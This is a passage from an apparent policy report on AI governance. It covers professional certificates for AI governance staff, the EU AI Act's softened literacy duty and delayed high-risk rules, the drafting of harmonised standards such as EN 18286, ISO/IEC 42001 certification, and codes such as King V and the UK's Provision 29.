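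The date of an assessment is also informative, because one that begins after engineers have finished the design can change little. It also helps to know who can overrule the officer, how often that has happened, and whether anyone wrote down the reason. An officer who has approved every project hasn't necessarily failed, because engineers may have learned to drop bad ideas before submitting them. An investigator can check by asking the engineers for an example of an idea they dropped and what they would expect the officer to refuse.

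The same comparison works for AI. Instead of the advertising team, the example would be a team that wants an agent to issue refunds without approval, and the outcome to compare would be whether the AI governance lead changed the agent's permissions.

### The new certificates in AI

The IAPP has offered its Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) certificate since 2024. The syllabus covers the foundations of AI governance, the laws and standards that apply, and how to govern AI development and use. According to IAPP's *AIGP Exam*, candidates answer 100 questions in two and three-quarter hours, at a test centre or at home. They pay $799, or $649 if they are members, and less for a second attempt. Candidates need no particular degree, job or earlier certificate.

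To keep the certificate, holders must earn 20 continuing education credits every two years (Training Camp, *IAPP AIGP Certification*). Non-members also pay a $250 maintenance fee every two years (IAPP, *AIGP Study Guide*, 2026).

ISACA limits its certificates in AI audit (AAIA) and AI security management (AAISM) to people who already hold a credential such as its own qualification for systems auditors, according to Training Camp's *What is AIGP*. Holders should therefore already know how to test a control, but the requirement excludes many of the lawyers and compliance staff whom the IAPP attracts. The Institute of Internal Auditors offers a certificate in AI-enabled coordinated assurance and a course on writing prompts.

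The exams test knowledge, but some of the work needs practice. Gina Adelphia, who heads internal audit at the property company Jones Lang LaSalle, says in The IIA's *Internal Audit Upskilling for Critical AI Capabilities* that study and courses help but won't drive auditors to master the craft. The insurer MetLife runs workshops in which its auditors test the controls on a real AI system against the company's AI policy. An association can't easily run such workshops for thousands of people, but it could ask candidates to submit a piece of work from their own job, as some professions do.

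### The EU softens its training duty

From February 2025, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act required organisations that provide or deploy AI systems to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. This gave sellers of AI training a strong legal argument. The duty applied whatever the size of the firm or the risk of the system, so it covered far more companies than the rest of the Act.

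The EU weakened the AI Act's literacy duty in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires organisations only to take measures "to support the development" of literacy, and they need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. The legislators' reasons, given in the recitals, were that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller ones most. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July. They also postponed the Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, which will delay some of the demand for people to check those systems.

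A company that does nothing still breaks the duty, but a regulator will find it hard to show that a company has done too little. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, tells companies in *AI literacy* that they do not need standardised training, outside certificates or an AI officer. It advises them to record what they have done, because a lack of literacy may count as a breach of their duty of care, especially if someone is harmed. It also points them to free courses. AI Campus, which provides some of these courses, welcomed the change as pragmatic in *EU AI Act* (2026).

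AI governance staff are in a weaker position than privacy staff because the GDPR created a protected post and the AI Act does not. Article 4 of the AI Act is now vague and carries little threat of enforcement, whereas Bamberger and Mulligan found that privacy rules in the United States were vague but actively enforced. Companies will probably just record that staff took an online course, unless customers or insurers ask for more.

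### Britain's attempt to build a profession

The UK government is trying to create a profession for people who check other organisations' AI systems. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, with an estimated 12,500 employees, and says the quality of what they sell is unclear. Certificates in the necessary skills exist, but the government found their quality hard to judge, and none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national body that assesses certifiers.

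To raise quality, the government considered certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying their methods, and accrediting their firms. It chose to start with individuals because too few technical standards existed for the other two. It also decided that a regulator for the profession would be premature, and instead gave a consortium preparatory work on a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information that assurance firms need from their clients. The map may prove the most useful, since even a well-qualified auditor can do little without access to the system, which clients often refuse on grounds of confidentiality.

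Research with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, showed that auditors need to understand AI's effects on society as well as technical compliance, and that those who audit governance need different skills from those who test models. Firms mostly train their own staff because outside courses are expensive and impractical. The government concluded that the IAPP's certificate may supply some of the skills, but that newcomers had no clear route into the work.

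A year later, BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, was chairing the consortium, and techUK, the technology industry's trade association, led its industry advisory group. In September 2026 the code of ethics and the skills framework were still in progress, and *One year on* (techUK, 2026) noted that the sector had no professional body to set and uphold standards. The pace is reasonable for a new profession, but anyone who hires an AI auditor this year has to judge the person without any of these to rely on. techUK's leading role also deserves watching, because it represents the kind of companies the auditors will check.

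### Certificate, registration or licence

A certificate shows that someone passed an exam or finished a course, and an employer who wants to know more has to ask. The issuer can withdraw the certificate, usually because the holder broke a code of conduct, didn't pay the fees or didn't keep up the required credits, but the former holder can go on doing the same job.

Registration adds an assessment of the person's experience and conduct against a professional standard. A registration body can investigate complaints and remove someone from its public list. Someone who is removed loses their livelihood if insurers, public purchasers or large customers accept only registered auditors, but otherwise loses only a credential.

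Some tasks, such as signing audit reports, legally require a licence, so people who lose theirs can no longer do that work. Licensing AI auditors today would mean writing the exam before the profession has agreed on what the job involves. The licence could lock in the wrong skills and reduce the supply of auditors when companies already struggle to find them.

For staff who manage AI inside a company, a certificate is enough evidence of knowledge. Rule-makers would do better to strengthen the role itself by giving these staff direct access to the board, the right to delay a launch, and protection from dismissal like that of a data protection officer. For outside auditors, registration looks like the right next step, provided public bodies agree to buy audits only from registered auditors. A licence could follow for a few narrow tasks with settled methods and serious consequences, such as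 assessing facial recognition for the police.

### Signs that a scheme is failing

The clearest warning sign that certification isn't changing a company's practice is a certified AI lead who has no say over any product. If the job description has the lead "advise" and "support" but not approve or stop anything, the certificate mainly benefits the company's reputation.

Syllabuses also go out of date. Anyone who studied Article 4 for an exam in the spring of 2026 learned a version of the law that changed that summer. Continuing education is supposed to keep people current, but the requirement can be easy to meet. The IAPP lets members claim credit for the page with Mulligan's talk on the importance of their role, and they submit the claim themselves. A stronger scheme would make everyone study the most important changes and retest them on the parts of the exam that have gone out of date.

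The third thing to check is what the training costs and who profits from it. Global Knowledge's *IAPP Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) + Exam* is a two-day class that costs $2,197, about $1,400 more than the exam alone. Training firms and associations gain when employers feel short of qualified people, and they supply many of the figures on the shortage. Training Camp, which also sells AIGP courses, cites IAPP research that only 1.5% of organisations are fully satisfied with their AI governance staffing. That figure may overstate the shortage, since few managers are fully satisfied with staffing of any kind.

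An association that relies on course fees has little reason to fail candidates or expel certificate holders. Before a rule-maker names a certificate in guidance, it should ask the issuer for the pass rate, the share of income that comes from training, and the number of people who have lost the certificate for bad work. If nobody has ever lost it, the issuer is selling training that may be useful, but it is not policing a profession.

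## Writing technical standards that the law recognises

The UK government put off certifying audit methods and accrediting audit firms because there were too few technical standards to judge them against. The European Union needs standards more urgently because its law relies on them. The AI Act requires providers (the companies that develop high-risk AI systems or sell them under their own name) to control risks, use suitable data and make human oversight possible, but leaves most of the technical detail to private standards organisations. Following their standards gives a company a legal advantage that no director's handbook or exam certificate can.

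To give companies this advantage, a text has to become a harmonised standard, which is a European standard that the European Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows one has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities must assume it meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

### From the law to the Official Journal

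The EU has made product law this way since 1985, when it decided to put only "essential requirements" into legislation and leave the technical details to standards. The European Commission described the procedure in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. For high-risk AI it runs as follows:

1. Legislators set the requirements. Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act deal with the system itself, including its data, accuracy and human oversight. Article 17 deals with the provider's quality management system.
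2. The Commission requests standards from CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies whose members are national standards organisations.
3. Their joint committee on AI, known as JTC 21, drafts the text. National standards bodies appoint its experts.
4. National bodies circulate the draft for public enquiry, send in comments and vote.
5. They normally vote again on the final text.
6. The Commission assesses the finished standard against the Act.
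7. The Official Journal cites it, and the presumption of conformity begins.

Member states and the European Parliament can still object after that, and the Commission may then withdraw the citation or restrict it.

The Commission controls the beginning and end of this route but has much less control over the middle. Seven of its officials attend JTC 21 as observers. They explain the Act to the experts and warn them of problems that would prevent citation, but they cannot vote and do not draft the standards. The EU's highest court ruled in James Elliott Construction (2016) that the Commission must monitor this work in detail. The Commission accepts that duty, but says it may not interfere with the technical content as long as the standard fits the law.

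Officials judge draft standards against a checklist. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and other people should be able to reproduce its tests. It should also set requirements for the product rather than for the company's competence or resources. That criterion suits a standard for a machine guard better than one for a management system. In February 2025 about a dozen officials applied the checklist to every AI draft and found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together.

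### One standard's journey

The first AI standard to complete the route was EN 18286, on quality management systems. The dates below come from Adam Leon Smith's newsletter article on the draft, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, and from Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks digital regulation.

| Date | Step | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests AI standards | |
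| October 2024 | The project for this standard wins approval | 17 months |
| 30 October 2025 | Public enquiry opens | 12 months |
| 22 January 2026 | Public enquiry closes | 12 weeks |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard | Under 6 months |
| 14 October 2026 | Its citation in the Official Journal takes effect | 3 months |

The whole process took almost 41 months, and the committee spent 29 of them producing a draft to show the public. Enquiry, adoption and citation together took less than a year, so a rule-maker who wants to speed up such a process should look first at how long experts take to agree on a scope and a first draft.

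EN 18286 has a narrow legal effect, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says that the standard "changes everything". It covers Article 17, which requires a provider to have written procedures for design, testing, data management, record-keeping and dealing with authorities. The provider's quality management system must also include risk management under Article 9, monitoring of products after sale under Article 72 and reporting of serious incidents under Article 73. As Leon Smith points out, "quality" has an unusual meaning here, referring to compliance with the Act and not to customer satisfaction.

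Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Article 17 requires it to carry out tests before, during and after development, and to decide how often to run them. Without a harmonised standard, the company has to work out for itself what would satisfy an inspector. If it uses EN 18286, it can show that its procedures follow each clause, and the inspector has to explain what is still missing. But the presumption doesn't cover how the software treats women or older applicants, which falls under the Act's rules on data and accuracy. The standards for those rules were still in draft in October 2026.

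Each new citation makes it easier for a company to comply, but it also moves providers of facial recognition systems closer to being allowed to assess their own products, as most other providers of high-risk systems may.

### Why the international standard did not serve

ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, had already published an AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. Adopting it would have saved JTC 21 much time, and companies already certified to it would have had only one management system to run. The Commission considered whether the standard could cover Article 17 but ruled it unsuitable, because it differs from the Act in its understanding of risk and in the purpose of the management system.

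ISO and the AI Act define "risk" differently. In ISO's general vocabulary, risk is the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and the organisation largely chooses its objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, and it aims to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a bank could decide to accept some wrongly refused loans, as long as it has considered the effects and recorded its reasons. Under the Act, the bank's own tolerance doesn't determine whether the risk is acceptable. COSO's guidance on generative AI has a similar limit, because it also starts from the organisation's objectives.

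Another difference is that ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company decide which of the standard's controls apply to it. Leon Smith explains that a harmonised standard cannot give providers this choice. EN 18286 does include notes and an annex that show users of ISO/IEC 42001 how the two standards fit together, so their earlier work is not wasted.

Anyone who plans to rely on an existing standard should compare definitions before clauses, because two documents can require the same risk register but different decisions about what goes in it.

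### When the committee is late

The Commission first asked for the AI standards by April 2025. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, had warned in 2024 that the experts were struggling to agree on new projects and their scope. This was partly because engineers have long experience of agreeing how strong a bolt should be, but far less of agreeing when a dataset is representative enough.

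The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, whether or not the standards existed. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to link the start date to the availability of standards or other support. Niestadt (2026) explains the plan to members of the European Parliament in *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The rules for uses such as hiring and credit would have applied six months after the Commission confirmed that support was ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. Telecoms companies wanted a year after the standards appeared. The technology industry association CCIA Europe preferred fixed dates, while consumer and civil society groups opposed the delay.

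Legislators postponed the rules in July 2026. The preamble to Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists among its reasons the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessors. The main high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and those for AI inside regulated products such as machinery apply from 2 August 2028. The Commission estimated that the delay would save businesses €68 million to €204 million.

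Private committees had thus helped to move the date of a public law. Some of the people who write the standards work for companies that save money from a later deadline. This doesn't show that anyone slowed the work on purpose, and honest disagreement is enough to explain the delay. Still, it is unwise to design a law so that its opponents gain from an unfinished draft. Article 41 of the Act provides a way around this by letting the Commission write its own "common specifications", but the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so. It has instead been preparing interim guidelines, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*. Guidelines would help companies understand the law, but only a harmonised standard or a common specification gives them the presumption of conformity.

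### The fast track and its critics

In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on two measures to recover some of the lost time, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. First, a small group of already active experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and the working groups would see them for information and final comments before the public enquiry. Second, if the enquiry vote was positive, there would be no second vote, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next version of the standard.

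Several committee members objected to the plan, warning that it could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a note by the law firm CMS. The drafts covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias, where technical choices most affect people's rights. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measure was exceptional and temporary, and that the enquiry remained open to everyone.

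The small drafting group at least addresses the slowest part of the process. Skipping the second vote is harder to defend because it saves relatively little time. EN 18286 was adopted and cited less than nine months after its enquiry closed, and a vote is only part of that period. Skipping the vote could also let a company gain the presumption of conformity from a text with known faults that the committee has promised to fix later.

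The schedule for the remaining standards is tight. The next important one, EN 18228 on risk management, was open for enquiry in Germany from 11 September to 11 November 2026, according to DIN (2026), the German standards body. If it moves at the speed of EN 18286, it will be cited in early August 2027, leaving providers four months to adapt before the duties apply. The Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists further drafts on logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity. A provider that waits for all of them will probably be late, so it makes sense to build the management system now and adjust the technical tests later.

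### Who writes the rules

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, reported in *Bias Baked In* (2025) that 55% of the 143 JTC 21 members it counted worked for companies or consultancies. The group then complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients and open the committee's minutes to the public.

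The Commission, however, says that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts, based on a questionnaire that a task group within JTC 21 sent them in March 2025. Part of the disagreement may come from the "independents", since a consultant could count as independent in one survey and corporate in the other. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement because the committee's list of members shows only which national body appointed each expert, and a code of conduct forbids participants from revealing one another's affiliations without consent when they use information from the meetings.

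The number of experts is also a poor measure of influence. National bodies hold the votes at the enquiry stage, while organisations such as the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) can only comment. The EU funds four groups to represent small firms, consumers, the environment and workers in all kinds of standards work. Together they receive about €4.2 million a year on average, of which ETUC gets €366,000. They find the process long and expensive, and they often lack people with the right skills. The fast track may have made this worse, because choosing a group of "already-active" experts favours organisations that can pay someone to attend every meeting.

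Some of these groups have nevertheless done well. The small-business organisation chairs the working group that produced EN 18286, and ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness, which publishes ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) and its companion issues for people outside the committee. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. However, *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by ANEC and its ally BEUC, calls for a system in which legislators do not delegate lawmaking and groups that speak for society can affect the result as well as attend.

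The Commission defends industry's large role on the grounds that companies hold much of the technical knowledge needed to write specifications and are the main users of the result. Those reasons are sound for questions such as how to keep tamper-proof logs. They are weaker when a standard touches on how large a difference in error rates between men and women a provider may accept, because engineers have no special authority on that. The European Commission (2025) conceded that bringing fundamental rights into a product safety law "might appear as a new challenge", and said its request to CEN and CENELEC had stressed the need for expertise in rights.

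Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration. The Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of their work and was trying to involve civil society more. But the decision also stressed transparency and made a series of suggestions. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) opened with the call for more transparency rather than the finding in the Commission's favour. The suggestions supported the campaigners' argument but do not bind the Commission.

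The dispute over public access to documents remains open. The EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that the public interest requires disclosure of finished harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission interprets this obligation as starting only when a standard is cited. So since October, people should have been able to obtain EN 18286 from the Commission on request, but not the minutes that would show who argued for which clause. The Commission believes releasing the minutes would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Access to drafts also matters, because they can still be changed. DIN charges from €173.40 for a copy of the risk-management draft, and one reader of Leon Smith's article on EN 18286 asked where people outside the process could find the text.

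The easiest improvement would be to publish experts' affiliations and clients. National bodies could then see which interests were missing before they voted, though publication would not bring those interests in. Some experts might speak less freely or stay away, which is a real drawback, but the Commission already publishes the members of its own expert groups. The Commission has proposed a new regulation to replace the one that governs European standards (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*), so there may soon be an opportunity to write such a rule into law.

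### What a certificate to ISO/IEC 42001 shows

Companies anywhere can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, and customers can ask for the certificate, although the standard gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Amazon Web Services announced its certificate in November 2024, and Anthropic, which builds the Claude models, followed in January 2025. Both companies use their certificates to reassure business customers.

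It is a management-system standard, so it covers how an organisation plans, documents and reviews its work, not how a product performs. The company first decides the scope, which could be the whole business or a single product. It then assesses its AI risks and its systems' possible effects on people, and writes a "statement of applicability" that lists the controls it has chosen and explains any it has left out. Managers must review the management system regularly, and the company must audit it internally.

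An outside certifier usually audits a company in two stages. Auditors first read the documents to see whether the company is ready. They then interview staff and inspect a sample of records to see whether people follow the procedures. A serious failure blocks the certificate until the company corrects it. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year in between. In 2025 ISO and the IEC added a standard on the competence of certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006.

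At the company with the recruitment software, an auditor would look for an assessment of how the software might affect applicants, a person responsible for it and a record of what happened after a complaint. If the company's policy requires a bias test every quarter, the auditor would ask for the last four results, but would not normally repeat the test or decide whether the remaining bias is acceptable. A company could therefore hold a valid certificate while selling software that treats some applicants badly, provided it had followed its own procedures and was working to improve them.

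The number of certificates would be a poor measure of AI safety. A certificate covering a company's entire product range would count the same as one covering a single chatbot. The number also rises for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a large customer requiring its suppliers to have a certificate.

### Lessons from ISO 14001

The best evidence on whether such certificates improve performance comes from ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management systems. It dates from 1996, and ISO's 2022 survey counted more than half a million certificates. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it requires companies to set targets and procedures but does not require a particular level of performance, such as a limit on pollution. The chemical industry's Responsible Care codes didn't either, but ISO 14001 involved outside certifiers from the start.

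*Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), by Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash, studied more than 3,000 American facilities that the government regulated as major sources of air pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than the others did, even after the study accounted for each facility's earlier emissions and compliance record, and for the chance that cleaner companies were more likely to seek certification. This is more encouraging than what King and Lenox found for Responsible Care, and outside checks may partly explain the difference.

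*ISO 14001 certification and environmental performance in Quebec's pulp and paper industry* (Barla, 2007) followed 37 mills over time and found less encouraging results. Certification didn't reduce the mills' discharge of suspended solids or their volume of waste water. The sample is small and covers one industry, but the result shows that the American average doesn't hold everywhere.

Differences in how seriously companies apply the standard probably explain some of the conflict. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011), by Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann, found that certified plants that implemented the standard thoroughly performed better than those that implemented it poorly, though their certificates looked the same to customers. Olivier Boiral and colleagues reviewed 94 studies in *Adoption and Outcomes of ISO 14001* (2018) and found that most reported benefits.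 Many of those studies relied on managers' accounts of their own companies, so the overall picture is probably too favourable.

The evidence supports a small average improvement, but results vary widely among companies with the same certificate. So far, there is less reason to expect even that much from ISO/IEC 42001. Environmental researchers could check certified companies against emissions data that plants had to report to the government. No comparable public record exists for harm from AI systems, so neither researchers nor customers can easily tell a thorough company from a careless one.

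The problem is worse because the company seeking a certificate chooses and pays the certifier, much as borrowers chose and paid the credit-rating agencies. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and three co-authors, describes an experiment with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there normally hired their own auditors, who tended to report pollution just below the legal limit. For a random selection of plants, the researchers and the state regulator instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report that a reading met the limit when it didn't, and their plants went on to reduce pollution.

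These audits for a regulator measured pollution against a legal limit, so the effect on AI certification might be smaller. But a public body that wants to rely on ISO/IEC 42001 could copy parts of the design by assigning certifiers to the companies it buys from, or by paying a second auditor to repeat a sample of audits.

A customer with less power can still ask a certified supplier for more than the certificate. The scope shows whether the certificate covers the product on sale. The statement of applicability shows which controls the supplier left out and why, and the latest audit report shows what the certifier found wrong. Some suppliers will refuse to share the report because it is confidential. The customer can then ask how many failures it listed and whether the supplier has corrected them.

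## Giving the guidance consequences

A supplier has a reason to get a certificate when a customer insists on seeing one. Customers don't insist on most of the guides, frameworks and courses that associations produce, so a company that ignores them usually loses nothing. An association can seldom change this without someone else to penalize companies that ignore its guidance or reward those that follow it.

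| Route | Who must act | What it costs the rule-maker |
|---|---|---|
| **Listing rule** | A stock exchange makes reporting against a code a condition of listing | Little money, but the rule reaches only listed companies |
| **Disclosure duty** | A legislator or regulator requires a statement, and investors react to it | Staff to read the statements, many of which will be vague |
| **Directors' liability** | Someone sues, and a court decides what a careful director would have done | Very little, but the rule-maker waits years and cannot control the result |
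| **Legal defence** | A legislature protects companies that follow a recognised framework | Some injured people lose their claims |
| **Procurement terms** | A buyer writes the text into its contracts | Possibly higher prices and fewer bidders, plus staff to check suppliers |
| **Insurance** | Insurers make cover or price depend on controls | Very little, but insurers care about their own losses and may refuse to cover AI at all |

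### A code with a stock exchange behind it

South Africa's corporate governance code has gained several of these consequences without becoming a statute. The code, named after the former judge Mervyn King, first appeared in 1994. The Institute of Directors in South Africa and the King Committee wrote the fifth edition, *King V Code on Corporate Governance for South Africa 2025* (2025), and published it on 31 October 2025. It applies to financial years that begin on or after 1 January 2026.

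King V has three levels. The top level consists of four outcomes of good governance: an ethical culture, performance and value creation, prudent control, and legitimacy. The middle level has 13 principles, each an objective that any organisation should pursue. They cover leadership, ethics, strategy and reporting; the board's composition, committees and delegation to management; risk, compliance, technology, pay and assurance; and stakeholder relations. The bottom level has more than 130 recommended practices, which boards may adapt to their organisation's size and nature.

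AI comes under the tenth principle, on data, information and technology. Boards should see that the organisation's use of AI adheres to nine values, including fairness, privacy and explainability, and that someone is clearly accountable for what its AI systems decide and do. People must be able to oversee and override the systems to a degree "commensurate with the level of risk to the organisation and its stakeholders". A bank that scores loan applications with a model would therefore need much stronger human checks than a shop with a chatbot that gives opening hours. Because the test includes risk to stakeholders, it goes further than COSO's guidance on generative AI.

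The practices include no threshold or test. Parmi Natesan, who heads the institute, defends the general wording in JSE Magazine's *Critical point*, arguing that technology changes too quickly for a governance code to name particular products. The previous edition, from 2016, did not go into detail on machine learning, according to Clyde & Co's *King V Code enhances principles regarding AI Governance and Cyber Risks* (2025).

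### Applying and explaining

A company that claims to follow King V must "apply and explain". It applies all 13 principles, explains any recommended practice that it has changed or not adopted, and finally gives the board's opinion on whether the company's governance has produced the four outcomes.

Under the previous edition, companies largely chose the format of these explanations. Natesan told IT-Online that the results often read as boilerplate. Companies must now complete a standard template, the Institute of Directors in South Africa's *King V Disclosure Framework* (2025). They must review it at least once a year and publish it on their websites. According to EBnet's *King V*, the template has a column for exceptions, and a company that departs from a recommended practice must say what it does instead.

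A retailer that lets a model set prices and gives staff no way to override it should now declare an exception and describe its alternative, such as a limit on how far the model may move a price in one day. An investor could then compare that answer with those of other retailers. In the past, the retailer could have written instead that its board takes the governance of technology seriously.

This approach is weak because companies declare their own exceptions. If the retailer's board believes that a monthly report counts as human oversight, it will declare no exception. King V only recommends that the board consider periodic assurance on technology. Natesan expects the first useful evidence when companies publish their disclosures for 2026, and thinks reporting may improve before companies change how they govern themselves.

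### What the exchange makes compulsory

The Johannesburg Stock Exchange requires listed companies to disclose in their annual reports how they have implemented the King code, although a web link is enough. A company that fails to comply risks public censure and penalties, according to Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026). The exchange also makes some of the code's recommended practices compulsory, such as those on how to classify directors and who may sit on the audit committee, according to *King V* (Kleitman, 2026), a law firm's comparison of the code with the listing rules. None of the items in that comparison concerns AI.

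A listed company must therefore report on King V's AI practices but need not adopt them. This obligation is weak, but the history of shareholder votes on executive pay shows how it could become stronger. In 2016 the King code recommended that shareholders hold an advisory vote on executive pay every year, and in June 2017 the JSE made the vote compulsory (JSE, 2026). From 22 May 2026, a change to company law required public companies to get shareholders' approval for their pay policies and reports, and the JSE proposed dropping its own rule for most companies.

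A director institute's recommendation became a statute in about ten years. Each party made a small change to something that already existed, and companies had years of practice before the law took effect. The exchange could do the same for human override of high-risk AI if the first disclosures show that some companies lack it without a good explanation.

Readers can also turn guidance into a rule without anyone's permission. King V treats more than nine years on a board as one factor in judging whether a director is still independent. So many people read this as a limit that the King Committee had to issue a clarification, as Davison (2026) reports in *King Committee clarifies 9-year ‘rule’ for director independence*. Joffe and Balyamujura (2026), in *King V is not a rulebook*, complain that stakeholders insist on identical practices whether or not they suit the company. Only two weeks earlier,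 the Chambers guide from their own law firm had described the nine-year provision as removing flexibility. Anyone who puts a number into AI guidance, even as an illustration, should expect investors and advisers to enforce it as a rule.

### Twenty-seven years from review to declaration

Britain began with a similar partnership. In 1998 its governance code called for directors of listed companies to review their internal controls every year and report to shareholders that they had done so. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) then convened a working party under Nigel Turnbull, a company director, to explain what a review involved. The 1999 Turnbull guidance advised boards to start from the company's main risks and to look at operations and legal compliance as well as finance. American regulators later accepted it as an alternative to COSO's framework under the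 Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

Until Provision 29 of the 2024 UK Corporate Governance Code took effect, boards had to describe how they had reviewed the controls but did not have to say whether the controls worked. For financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026, a board must declare whether the company's material controls were effective at the end of the year, describe any that were not, and say what it is doing about them. The first declarations will appear in 2027.

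The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which now writes the code, made this change without legislation. The government had planned to require a statement on internal controls by law, but Mondaq's *Corporate Law Update* (2026) reports that the government abandoned the bill and that Provision 29 has effectively taken its place. The duty is weaker as a result. Under "comply or explain", a company may decline to make the declaration if it gives its reasons. No outside auditor has to confirm the declaration, and each board decides which of its controls are material.

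Provision 29 doesn't mention AI, but the Chartered Governance Institute, whose members include company secretaries, has connected the two. Its report *Equipping Governance Professionals to Lead AI Conversations* (Dotto, 2026) suggests questions for boards, including whether the company's management of AI risk meets the expectations of Provision 29 and, if not, whether the board can justify that. The connection is reasonable. If a lender relies on a model to approve loans, it is hard to see how the controls on that model could be immaterial. An association can add an AI question to an existing duty by publishing a report, without waiting for a rule-maker to write a new duty.

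The institute's survey also shows why boards need the question. Asked who was responsible for overseeing AI, 38 of 73 respondents said management alone, 18 named a board committee and 17 named the full board. Of 79 answers to a question about an error in a company's disclosures, 29 named the board, 28 named management and nine named the vendor. Those answers are more divided than Dotto's claim that respondents overwhelmingly held the board legally accountable for AI errors suggests.

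### The quality of explanations

The British and South African systems have different labels but work similarly. Listed companies in Britain must also apply the code's broad principles and explain how they do so. "Comply or explain" covers only the code's detailed provisions. Britain's longer record is therefore a fair guide to how companies' explanations under King V might turn out.

The FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) found that 25 of 100 randomly chosen companies disclosed a departure from at least one provision, down from 73 in the 2022 review, 63 in 2023 and 28 in 2024. Part of the fall has an innocent explanation. Many companies used to report departing from the provision aligning executives' pensions with those of other staff, but only three in the latest sample did.

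Companies may also find it safer to comply than to explain. The FRC (2026) felt it necessary to advise investors and their advisers that a well-reasoned departure is not a governance failure. If investors penalize any departure, "comply or explain" works much like a rule, and a company with a sensible alternative has little reason to mention it. An official who wants an AI practice to spread quickly may welcome that pressure, but it also encourages companies to say they comply when they barely do.

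The explanations vary. In 2025 eight companies departed from the provision that boards should have an outsider help review their performance at least every three years. The FRC paraphrases one weak explanation, in which the company said an anonymous questionnaire had been enough to get honest feedback. The company did not say when an outsider had last been involved, why none was involved this time, or whether one would be next year. The FRC prefers an explanation that covers all three and describes what the internal review found.

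A quarter of a century after the Turnbull guidance, 25 of the 130 companies that the FRC examined in 2024 did not report clearly on whether their internal controls were effective, according to the IR Society's *FRC’s latest review of corporate governance reporting* (2024). In its 2025 review, the FRC criticised generic statements such as "People are central to our success", and companies could easily write similar ones about responsible AI.

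A template for AI explanations could prevent some of this by requiring the company to state which systems the departure covers, what protects people in the meantime and when the departure will end. Someone also has to read the answers. The FRC reads explanations from only a sample of companies each year, which keeps the cost down but leaves most companies confident that no official will read theirs.

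The SEC has no AI-specific disclosure rule. The general law applies instead and requires companies to disclose what is material to investors and not to mislead them (Pinedo, Breyer and Edrington, *Market Trends 2025/26*, 2026). A company that boasts about its AI controls therefore takes a legal risk that it could avoid by saying nothing. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes specific duties based on AI's material effects on a business and its customers rather than on technical thresholds. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, has started on the text that such duties would need. Its *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft for testing, builds on existing reporting standards so that companies need not report the same thing twice.

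### When a court looks for a standard

A court can also judge a company's conduct against a voluntary code long after the company ignored it. In a South African case from 2006, the directors of the Stilfontein gold mine had all resigned to avoid complying with government orders. According to Business Media MAGS, the court rebuked them and measured their conduct against the second King code, which had no legal force. South African company law does not regulate how boards use AI, as allAfrica's *AI Has Arrived in South Africa's Boardrooms* (2026) notes, so a judge in an AI case would have good reason to look at King V.

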